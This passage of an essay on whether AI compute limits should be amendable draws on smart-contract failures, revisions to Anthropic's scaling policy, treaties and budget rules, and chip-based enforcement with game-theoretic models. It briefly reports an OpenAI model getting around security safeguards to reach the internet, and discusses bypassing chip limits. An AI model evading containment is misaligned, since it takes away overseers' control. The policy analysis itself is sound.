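The next large group of victims was not rescued, although their claim to a rescue was at least as good. Parity made software wallets that let several people control ether jointly. Each wallet contained little code and forwarded most instructions to one shared contract, called a library. Parity had written the library's address permanently into every wallet.

In July 2017, thieves took $34 million from Parity wallets because anyone could call the function that set a wallet's owner, even after the wallet had one. Parity released a corrected version of the shared library that wallets relied on, but nobody ran the set-up step that would have given the library itself an owner. In November 2017, a user ran that step, became the owner and used an owner's powers to destroy the library's code. The wallets still held more than 500,000 ether, but nobody could move it because the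 code needed to carry out their instructions was gone. Wang and colleagues put the loss at about $155 million.

A proposal in 2018 would have restored the library's code through another change to Ethereum. It failed, and the ether stayed locked.

In some ways the Parity rescue would have been easier than the first, since there was no thief to take the ether from. But the thief in 2016 held about 4% of all ether, which Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) reports was enough to destabilise the entire ecosystem. The Parity freeze affected only about 0.5% of the ether at the time, and many people feared that a second exception would invite endless requests for more. An improvised power to amend seems likely to help those whose losses threaten everyone else. If a chip limit had no official amendment procedure, a laboratory with powerful friends might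 still get an exception, while a small one probably would not.

### Tornado Cash and the courts

Tornado Cash's code worked as written. A user deposits a standard sum, such as 100 ether, into a shared pool and receives a secret note. Anyone with the note can later withdraw the same amount to a different address. If enough people use the pool, outsiders cannot match deposits to withdrawals. One user wanted this privacy to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers, while North Korean hackers used the pools to launder stolen money.

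The developers gave up control in two steps. First, 1,114 contributors helped generate the cryptographic values that the pools use to check withdrawals, so that nobody could forge a withdrawal unless all the contributors colluded. The developers then updated the contracts to remove their own power over them. At least twenty contracts became permanently unchangeable, according to the later court opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024). Storm told CoinDesk that little could now be blamed on the developers.

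In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash. Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that OFAC alleged criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. The sanctions could deter users, but the pools kept working for anyone who ignored the ban.

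Six users sued, and on 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. The sanctions law allows the president to block foreign property. Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own code that no one can change, remove or keep others from using. He also noted that the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions. He called the government's concerns legitimate but left it to Congress to update the law, which dates from 1977.

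The U.S. Department of the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the department's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. The core contracts still have no administrator and cannot be paused or upgraded, according to L2BEAT's *Tornado Cash*.

Defenders of immutability can fairly call this a success, because the rule survived pressure from the US government. But money launderers also benefited from its survival, and immutability did not protect the developers in the way Storm had expected, because governments that cannot change a rule can still punish the people who made it. Dutch authorities arrested one developer, Alexey Pertsev, on money-laundering charges, and US prosecutors indicted Storm and a third developer, Roman Semenov.

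The ruling also gives developers an incentive to make contracts unchangeable. Levin and colleagues note that its reasoning does not explicitly extend to changeable contracts, which OFAC may still be able to sanction. Yet Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation requiring the contracts of decentralised autonomous organisations to "be capable of upgrade or amendment". A developer who complies may lose the ruling's protection.

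A maker of chips with a permanent limit could truthfully tell any government that it had no way to lift the limit. That would help if a government wanted a forbidden training run. But the maker would have to give the vaccine laboratory the same answer, even if a court agreed that the limit should never have applied to the laboratory.

### Replaceable code behind a fixed address

Most developers who want to be able to repair their contracts use the proxy pattern, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Upgradeable Smart Contract Patterns* (Meisami and Bodell, 2023) explains in detail. The pattern splits a program into two contracts. The first, the proxy, has a fixed address and holds the money and records. The second contains the working code. The proxy stores the second contract's address and forwards every request to it. To upgrade the program, an administrator releases a new code contract and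 replaces the stored address with that contract's address. Users keep sending requests to the same proxy and their balances stay where they were, so they may not notice the change.

Parity's wallets also forwarded requests to code at another address, but they had no function for changing that address. With such a function, their owners could have switched to a working library.

The administrator changes which code the proxy runs, but the code stored on the blockchain still never changes. Petrie and colleagues' FlexHEG device is similar in that a permanent processor applies a replaceable ruleset. In both designs, the permanent part determines who may replace the rest.

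Three research teams have measured how often developers use this power.

| Study | Upgradeable contracts found | Share ever upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Qasse and colleagues | About 3% of more than 44 million on Ethereum | 0.34% |
| Liu and colleagues | 57,118 of 1.5 million open-source contracts on eight blockchains | 1.81% of the 32,186 traced on Ethereum |
| Wang and colleagues | 830,387 on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain | About 10% |

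The shares differ mainly because the teams counted different things. In *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design*, Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson (2024) searched for seven standard patterns and relied on the announcements that contracts record when they change versions, so they would have missed unannounced upgrades. In *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) checked which code each proxy pointed to at different dates. Wang and colleagues considered only contracts that had already run code from at least two other contracts, which raised their percentage by excluding ordinary proxies that had only ever used one version.

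All three teams agree that upgrades are rare. This is weak evidence that the power to upgrade is unnecessary, because most smart contracts are barely used. Qasse and colleagues found that 90.16% had recorded only one transaction, usually the one that created them. Among Ethereum contracts that follow the most common proxy standard, Wang and colleagues found that 55% had changed their code at least once. An AI limit on thousands of expensive chips would have more in common with those proxy contracts than with contracts that are barely used.

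### How upgrades go wrong

Wang and colleagues collected 37 security incidents related to upgrades, involving more than $400 million. The two Parity failures account for $189 million of that, even though Parity's wallets could not switch to another library. The list also leaves out Euler Finance, which lost $200 million in 2023 after an upgrade added a faulty function, according to Liu and colleagues. It ends before February 2025, when thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking its staff into approving a code change. The total is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous upgrades are, but the individual cases show what can go wrong.

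A fix made in good faith can create a new vulnerability. On 26 April 2024 thieves used a logic error to steal about $300,000 from Pike Finance, a service for moving assets between blockchains. Its developers upgraded the contract to fix the error, but the new code arranged the stored data differently and could no longer find the record showing that set-up was complete. This allowed another attacker to run the set-up again, become administrator, install a malicious version and steal $1.6 million.

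Requiring several people to approve a change doesn't always prevent theft. The lending service Radiant had this requirement, but in October 2024 attackers obtained enough of the approvers' keys to take about $58 million. Upgrades can also be hard to see, even though the ledger is public. The most popular tools for inspecting the two blockchains failed to recognise 64,273 of the 83,085 upgraded contracts that Wang and colleagues found. Some contracts displayed a decoy address, so that anyone checking them would read the wrong code.

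Still, the ability to upgrade can prevent losses. Liu and colleagues looked at 42 contracts from which attackers had stolen more than $2 billion in total. Fifteen used proxies, so their developers could have added protective checks through a simple upgrade. A warning would have been of little use for the contracts that could not be upgraded.

### Could proofs make immutable code safe?

Supporters of immutable code can answer that The DAO and Parity failed because of programming mistakes, and that mathematics can now rule out such mistakes. Programmers can write a specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof. Buterin asked for such tools on the day of The DAO attack. These proofs used to take experts months, but AI has greatly reduced the work.

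Formal verification could have caught The DAO's flaw. A specification could have said that no investor may withdraw more than their share. Any attempt to prove that the code met this condition would have failed, which would have led the developers to the mistake.

Parity's library is a harder case. An obvious specification would have allowed only an owner to destroy the library, and the code met that condition. The user became its owner before destroying it. To prevent the disaster, the specification would also have had to stop anyone from becoming the library's owner. Someone who thought of that condition would probably have noticed the missing set-up step anyway.

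A specification may also be right for one contract but overlook others that depend on it. In May 2023 the lending service Aave upgraded a contract and removed a form of request that other contracts still used. The change froze about $110 million for a week. A proof could not have settled the argument over Tornado Cash, because its pools did what their developers intended, and the US government objected to that intention, or at least to its consequences.

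Engineers could prove that the chips stop whenever their combined count reaches the 10²⁶ FLOP limit. Such a proof would be valuable, but it would assume that 10²⁶ is the right number, that a second run starting from an existing model counts as a separate run, and that vaccine models need no exemption. It would also assume that the hardware works as the engineers describe, even when an owner with a well-equipped laboratory tries to tamper with it. In the earlier calculation, p was the probability that a cap turns out to be wrong. Proofs reduce the part of p that comes from faulty code, but not the part that comes from better algorithms or a badly chosen number.

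Liu and colleagues argue that developers should verify each upgrade as well as checking the code before release, because requirements and surroundings change. Proofs may therefore be more useful for amendable rules than for fixed ones. Before accepting a new ruleset, a chip could require a proof that the ruleset preserved certain conditions, such as the number of signatures needed for the next change. The approvers could then correct the cap but not abolish the procedure that constrains them.

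### From ledgers to chips

The lessons of the smart-contract failures apply most directly to chips when many devices depend on one component. All the frozen Parity wallets relied on a single library, and every guarantee processor would probably run much the same firmware. A mistake in that firmware could stop every laboratory at once. The mistake might well be in a routine part of the code that gets little attention, like Parity's set-up step.

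Chips that accept no updates would be harder to repair than a blockchain. Ethereum's users carried out the fork by installing new software, but these chips would have to be replaced, which would take years. The fork could also undo the theft completely, because the stolen ether was only an entry in a ledger. Replacing chips would not give a laboratory back the months it had lost during an epidemic, or eliminate a dangerous model that its developer had already trained and copied.

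People who disagreed about the fork could use separate ledgers. Supporters of Ethereum Classic kept the rule they believed in, and this did little harm to anyone on the other ledger. States that disagree about an AI limit cannot separate so easily, because an uncontrollable system built under one state's looser rule could harm people everywhere.

Smart-contract developers can also choose how much to risk on code they may be unable to repair, which was the point of Buterin's $10 million ceiling. Designers of a red line for AI do not have this choice, because the training runs they most need to control are the ones that could do the most damage.

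## What happened when rule-makers could change their own limits

The frozen Parity wallets are a good reason to keep some power to change a limit. But whoever holds that power may use it to escape the limit once obeying it becomes a burden. AI companies already face this temptation, because they wrote their own safety limits and kept the right to revise them. Governments have decades of experience with treaties and budget laws they can change.

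### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to adopt a stricter level of protection against misuse and theft. If its safety procedures could not keep up, it had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

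No device enforced the policy. Anthropic tested its own models, judged whether they had crossed a threshold, and could rewrite the thresholds.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate. This widened the exception to cover ordinary competition, in which a rival might well have weaker safeguards.

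Anthropic also changed smaller rules as they began to constrain it, according to its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month in which it first applied the third safety level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. A March 2025 revision instead tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

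### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list is modest and includes keeping existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The more demanding safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now only recommendations to the industry.

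Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do while the question was open. Two weeks later, version 3.0 left only a much higher threshold for automated research: AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

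In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls nonbinding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one of these goals almost three months early, in October 2026, when it completed an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. One company might be unable to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged that the strongest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Governments had also moved slowly, and tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no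 longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that it was high either. By the time a longer laboratory study had finished, more powerful models were available.

The company also described a collective action problem. If it paused while less careful developers continued, they would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company repeated the point in June 2026, saying that a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other (Quartz, 2026).

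Another of its arguments applies to any limit where those bound by it measure their own compliance. Under the old policy, declaring a threshold crossed could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. Stricter consequences could therefore lead a company to measure less honestly. This is a good reason to have someone other than the company do the measuring, but it does not by itself justify removing the consequences.

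Critics replied that a company has not committed itself to a pause if it can delete the commitment when the time comes. In their view, whether Anthropic paused would depend on whether its leaders still wanted to. Some critics recalled employees telling them that the policy bound the company, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and said that people had chosen careers because of it. Defenders answered that Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and that it had contained an escape clause from the start. Both points are true, but a reader of the 2023 text would have expected the thresholds and safeguards to change, rather than the pause itself to disappear.

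Williams and Freund were rather negative at first about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had never thought a pause was likely. Keeping the promise and then invoking the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding, so they prefer an honest withdrawal. They also value the Risk Reports, although Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

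Their verdict on what Anthropic should have done in February 2026 is reasonable, given the company's position at the time. It is also a harsh judgement on the original promise, which apparently nobody still expected the company to keep. Hart and Moore's parties could escape a contract only by agreeing to replace it, but Anthropic needed no one else's agreement to change its promise.

### A threshold crossed and a voluntary delay

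The policy has changed four more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.2 gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that was set up to protect Anthropic's public mission. The Trust can now request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still listed as current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

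Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive drafts of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market flotation. In the draft of 2 November, the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the remaining research threshold. In the draft of 10 November, it announced that it had done so, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

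The case also shows how much depends on who does the measuring. The threshold is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In August Anthropic reported a less than twofold acceleration, but the evaluation organisation METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Outsiders cannot easily judge for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

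Under version 3.0, meeting this threshold obliges Anthropic only to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company nonetheless postponed the main training of its next models by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) adds that OpenAI delayed training in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards to reach the internet.

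So a company may hold back without a binding promise, which counts against the most cynical reading of version 3.0. Anthropic's shares even rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), though one day's trading is weak evidence about what a long pause would cost. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it when it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and wants a law that would slow all the leading companies together.

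### Ozone limits that many states can change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members can change a limit without renegotiating the treaty. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after official notice, the new limit binds every member, including any that voted against it. A state that cannot accept it has to leave the treaty.

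This procedure, called adjustment, works only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the members agreed to an amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that harm the climate rather than the ozone layer, but the US Senate did not approve it until 2022.

The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main cause of ozone damage, by 1999. Scientists soon found that the damage was worse than the negotiators had assumed. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. A fixed treaty would have allowed half the original use to continue indefinitely. The protocol also requires a review of the scientific and economic evidence at least every four years, which gives members a regular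 chance to act on bad news.

The members have also sometimes loosened the rules, mostly through narrow exemptions. After the 1996 deadline, they continued to approve fixed annual quantities of CFCs for asthma inhalers. The vaccine laboratory would need a similar exemption from the 10²⁶ FLOP limit. Exemptions can also be large. Industrial countries were due to phase out methyl bromide, which farmers use to sterilise soil, by 2005, but the United States obtained an exemption that year for about 37% of its 1991 baseline. Its exemptions then shrank, and the last was for 2016. The members could reduce them because they had approved quantities for particular years instead of changing the limit itself.

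Companies had less to gain from a loose limit than one might expect. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, could sell substitutes to the same customers, and it announced in 1988 that it would stop producing CFCs. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that left would lose some of that trade. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. A government that voted for a stricter limit therefore did not have to fear that foreign factories would take over the business, as Anthropic feared its rivals would.

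### Adding nerve agents to a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates its ban from the lists that help inspectors enforce it. The convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is listed. The lists, called schedules, name chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.

Changing the ban is very hard. A majority of all members must vote for the amendment at a special conference, no member may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Technical changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure. If the convention's 41-state Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a state objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. An approved change normally binds all members 180 days after they learn of its approval,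 without ratification.

States first used this procedure to add chemicals after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Novichok agents were not on the schedules, so the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them. Britain blamed Russia for the attack. Russia denied responsibility and proposed its own list of chemicals to add. In November 2019 the full conference approved additions from both proposals by consensus, and they took effect in June 2020.

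This is encouraging, because states that deeply distrusted each other agreed on a stricter rule. But it was an easy case, because almost no legitimate industry used these chemicals, so declaring them was little burden on states, and using them as weapons was already banned. The additions also took 27 months from the attack, which is fast for a treaty but would be slow for an AI limit that a new training method had made obsolete.

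### Automatic cuts that Congress could cancel

In 1985 the US Congress tried to limit its own deficits with automatic spending cuts. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set deficit targets that fell each year, reaching zero by 1991. If forecasts showed a deficit more than $10 billion above the target, cuts would follow without another vote. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes, although the act exempted some, including Social Security, the public pension system.

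The first cuts, of $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court struck down the trigger in *Bowsher v. Synar*, because the act assigned the decisive calculation to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress voted to keep the first cuts. In 1987 it passed a law that restored the trigger by assigning the calculation to the White House budget office, but the law also raised the deficit targets and postponed the deadline for balancing the budget to 1993.

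| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985, $ billion | Target set in 1987, $ billion | Actual deficit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The new trigger depended on a deficit forecast at the start of the year, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out higher, so it rewarded optimistic forecasts. In October 1989 the budget office forecast a deficit of about $116 billion for the coming year and ordered cuts of about $16 billion. Congress scaled the cuts back within three months. The deficit came to $221 billion, partly because of a recession and the rescue of failed savings banks. By the autumn of 1990 the act would have required cuts of more than $80 billion, and Congress replaced the deficit targets instead.

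The new law limited what Congress did rather than the deficit, which also depends on the economy. Under its pay-as-you-go rule, Congress had to offset new tax cuts or benefit increases, or automatic spending cuts would follow. Lawmakers largely complied while deficits were high. After the budget reached a surplus in 1998, they passed measures without paying for them and ordered the budget office to erase the cost from its tally. The rule expired in 2002. A new version in 2010 produced no automatic cuts in its first 15 years because Congress repeatedly postponed or excluded the cost of its laws. In December 2017, for instance, Congress passed a large tax cut and exempted it from the tally in the same week.

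Automatic cuts did take effect in March 2013, under another law, and reduced spending for that year by about $85 billion. Hardly anyone in Congress wanted those particular cuts, but the two parties could not agree on a replacement in time. They later agreed to raise the law's spending caps for every year from 2014 to 2021. A trigger that a legislature can cancel may hold as long as legislators disagree about what to do instead.

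### Who gains from a looser limit

Where rules gave way, the people who had to obey them could also change them. Congress wanted to spend more and tax less, and it needed only its own votes and the president's signature to change its limits. Anthropic wanted to keep up with its competitors and could change its own limits without anyone else's consent. The chance that somebody would loosen a correct limit, called q in the earlier calculation, is likely to be high when the rule-maker gains from loosening it and can act alone, and to rise as the limit becomes harder to obey.

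Having many rule-makers does not solve this if they all gain from a loose limit. Members of the International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, could change catch limits by a three-quarters vote. In the commission's early decades, most members hunted whales, and they repeatedly set Antarctic limits above the level that scientists advised. The commission did not vote to suspend commercial whaling until 1982, after many countries without whaling fleets had joined.

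For an AI limit, this suggests giving some of the signatures to states that have no leading AI developer. They would share the danger from an uncontrollable system but profit less from building one. Counting the developers' home states as independent approvers would not be enough, because they might all want a higher cap in the same year. But states without developers may care too little about the research that a strict cap prevents, so they probably should not be able to decide alone.

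A common limit also removes Anthropic's best reason for loosening its own, but only if the common limit covers the main competitors. Under a treaty without the United States or China, members would worry about rivals much as Anthropic did, and they might loosen their limits too.

Publicity did not stop Anthropic or Congress from loosening their rules, even though Anthropic published most versions of its policy with the changes marked and Congress votes in public. It did let critics see exactly what had changed, and it probably made the changes more embarrassing. Public measurements may be the greater need. Members of the Montreal Protocol report every year how much of the controlled chemicals they produce, import and export, so the others can see how close each member is to its limit. By contrast, METR could publish its conclusions about Anthropic but not most of the evidence behind them.

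These few cases are not a random sample. People study the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded, and Gramm-Rudman-Hollings partly because it failed visibly. Treaties that no one adjusted attract less attention. It is also easier to see that a limit moved than to judge whether it should have. A cut of more than $80 billion during the recession of 1990 might have done more harm than missing the target, in which case Congress was right to abandon the target. The ozone case may be the least typical in the respect that matters most for AI, because chemical companies had another product to sell when governments tightened the limit, whereas AI developers have not yet found a good substitute for a larger training run.

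## Choosing between automatic blocking and verified promises

Anthropic and the US Congress could abandon their limits because only their own promises bound them. States that agree on a red line for AI could use chips to make crossing it physically difficult, or only to detect when a state has crossed it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares the two approaches. In a ruleset agreement, FlexHEG devices block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone. In a verification agreement, the devices run anything but can prove what they have run. If a state exceeds the limit or stops supplying proof, the others decide how to respond, and they would probably drop the limit too.

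Under a ruleset agreement, the vaccine laboratory's chips would stop on the fifty-eighth day. Under a verification agreement they would keep running, and the laboratory's government would have to persuade the other states to tolerate a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But a verification agreement would also leave a laboratory building the system that the states feared able to continue past that day.

### The case for blocking

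A state cannot immediately quit a ruleset agreement, because its chips keep applying the rules even if its government announces that it is withdrawing. It would first have to break into the chips or build unrestricted ones. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so the other states would have time to react.

Blocking also works on chips that disappear. Under a verification agreement, a government could report some chips as lost and move them to a secret data centre, and nobody could easily prove that it was lying. Under a ruleset agreement, the missing chips would still block a forbidden run. In theory, states could then stop tracking who owns each chip, though they would still need some inspections to catch tampering.

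Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, add that punishment may come too late if a violation causes a catastrophe, so they want chips that prevent violations as well as detect them.

None of this helps with chips that lack the device. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that as dangerous training needs less computation, finding hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and perhaps millions have no known owner, and a new ruleset would not bind those chips.

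### The case for verification

A verification agreement gives nobody power over another state's machines. A chip's owner knows what is being proved and to whom, and can refuse an improper demand. A ruleset agreement makes each state depend on others to approve changes to its own chips. Mechanisms that let an outsider switch chips off are even harder for states to accept. Ansari considers the main objection to them political, because many states would not tolerate foreigners having such leverage.

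Inspectors can also ask what a computation is for. A chip cannot detect whether a search for software vulnerabilities is meant to protect a network or attack one.

Verification could also start sooner, because Ansari rates physical inspection as usable today. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) doubt that hardware security is robust enough yet. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accordingly lists inspectors and tamper-proof cameras among its methods. It would require chips to stay powered off where inspectors cannot verify their use.

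States can combine the approaches. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could block the training of a few especially dangerous kinds of model, while developers of other powerful models supply verifiable safety tests. The draft treaty also allows its governing council to disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. That would strengthen verification, but verification is attractive because it avoids giving anyone such power over other states' machines.

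### Sudden collapse and secret bypass

A verification agreement leaves every state with large amounts of unrestricted computing power. If the agreement collapses, each state can immediately use its chips for the training methods it had given up. Aarne and Petrie call this reserve a compute overhang.

The overhang grows while states keep their promises. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If compute doubles every six months, the countries have 16 times as much after two years. A follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started when the pause began, but only 5.7 months if it started two years later. The visible gap between the countries would be the same in both cases.

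A ruleset agreement fails differently. Suppose one state finds a firmware flaw that lets it remove the limit from all its chips at once. Its rivals' chips would still enforce the limit, and if changing the rules requires the cheating state's signature, that state can refuse to let them lift it. Aarne and Petrie warn that even the possibility of such a one-sided bypass could make ruleset agreements unacceptable to important states.

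Factory checks offer only partial protection. If inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices and somebody has altered a batch of 1,000, the inspectors have a 63% chance of sampling at least one altered device. But a flaw in the shared firmware would be present in every device, including those that passed inspection.

### When keeping the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a small model to work out when a state would rather keep an agreement than cheat. Two states or blocs have agreed to a limit. If one secretly defects, the other eventually finds out and abandons the limit too. They then race until one of them dominates or a catastrophe ruins both. The model has four quantities:

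- U(C) is the value to a state of keeping the agreement, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A figure of 1.5 means that winning is one and a half times as good as the agreement.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins, provided that no catastrophe occurs. It is close to 0.5 if the other side notices at once, and higher if the defector gets a head start.

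Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A defector therefore gains something only if the world avoids catastrophe and the defector wins. Keeping the agreement is better when

U(W) · (1 − P(doom)) · P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so the defector's chance of winning must stay below 1/1.35, or 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection could plausibly achieve this. With U(W) = 2, the chance must stay below 0.56, which leaves almost no room for a head start. Once U(W) exceeds about 2.2, defecting is the better choice even if the other side notices immediately.

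The encouraging result thus depends heavily on the figure of 1.5, which Aarne and Petrie chose as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it near 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, but even if that is true, a government will act on its own estimate.

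At some level of danger, defecting never pays, even for a state certain to beat its rival. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the condition gives

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print this threshold as 1/U(W), but their numerical examples do not depend on the error. The two formulas agree only when U(W) = 2. At U(W) = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the printed one is 67%, which is too cautious. At U(W) = 4, the correct threshold is 75% and the printed one is 25%, which is falsely reassuring. If a state valued winning at 4 and put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, the agreement would be stable under the printed rule. Yet defecting with an even chance of winning would be worth 4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4, more than the 1 the state would get from complying.

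The same condition applies to joining. A leading state with an 80% chance of winning would stay out at U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, because racing would be worth 1.08. It would join if it estimated P(doom) at above about 17%, or if the other side offered enough concessions.

### Losing the race and losing everything

The model's least realistic assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that a state would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. They expect that allowing for this would make defection somewhat more tempting, but it can also make it less tempting. The following table keeps U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1 and changes the other two values.

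| Value of losing | Value of catastrophe | Keeping the agreement pays if P(W\|D) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.81 |
| 0 | −5 | Any value: defecting never pays |

If losing is fairly tolerable, a state risks less by racing, and when the value of losing is 0.75, even instant detection does not protect the agreement. If catastrophe is much worse than losing, a 10% risk of it can outweigh a certain victory.

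Other models separate the two outcomes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the loser almost nothing, much as Aarne and Petrie do, but counts the harm from catastrophe separately. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let that harm exceed everything a state could gain by winning. When the harm is great enough, each state prefers to pause whatever its rival does. There can be a lower range in which each will pause only if it expects the other to, which Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call a trust dilemma. If the harm is lower still, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly tied.

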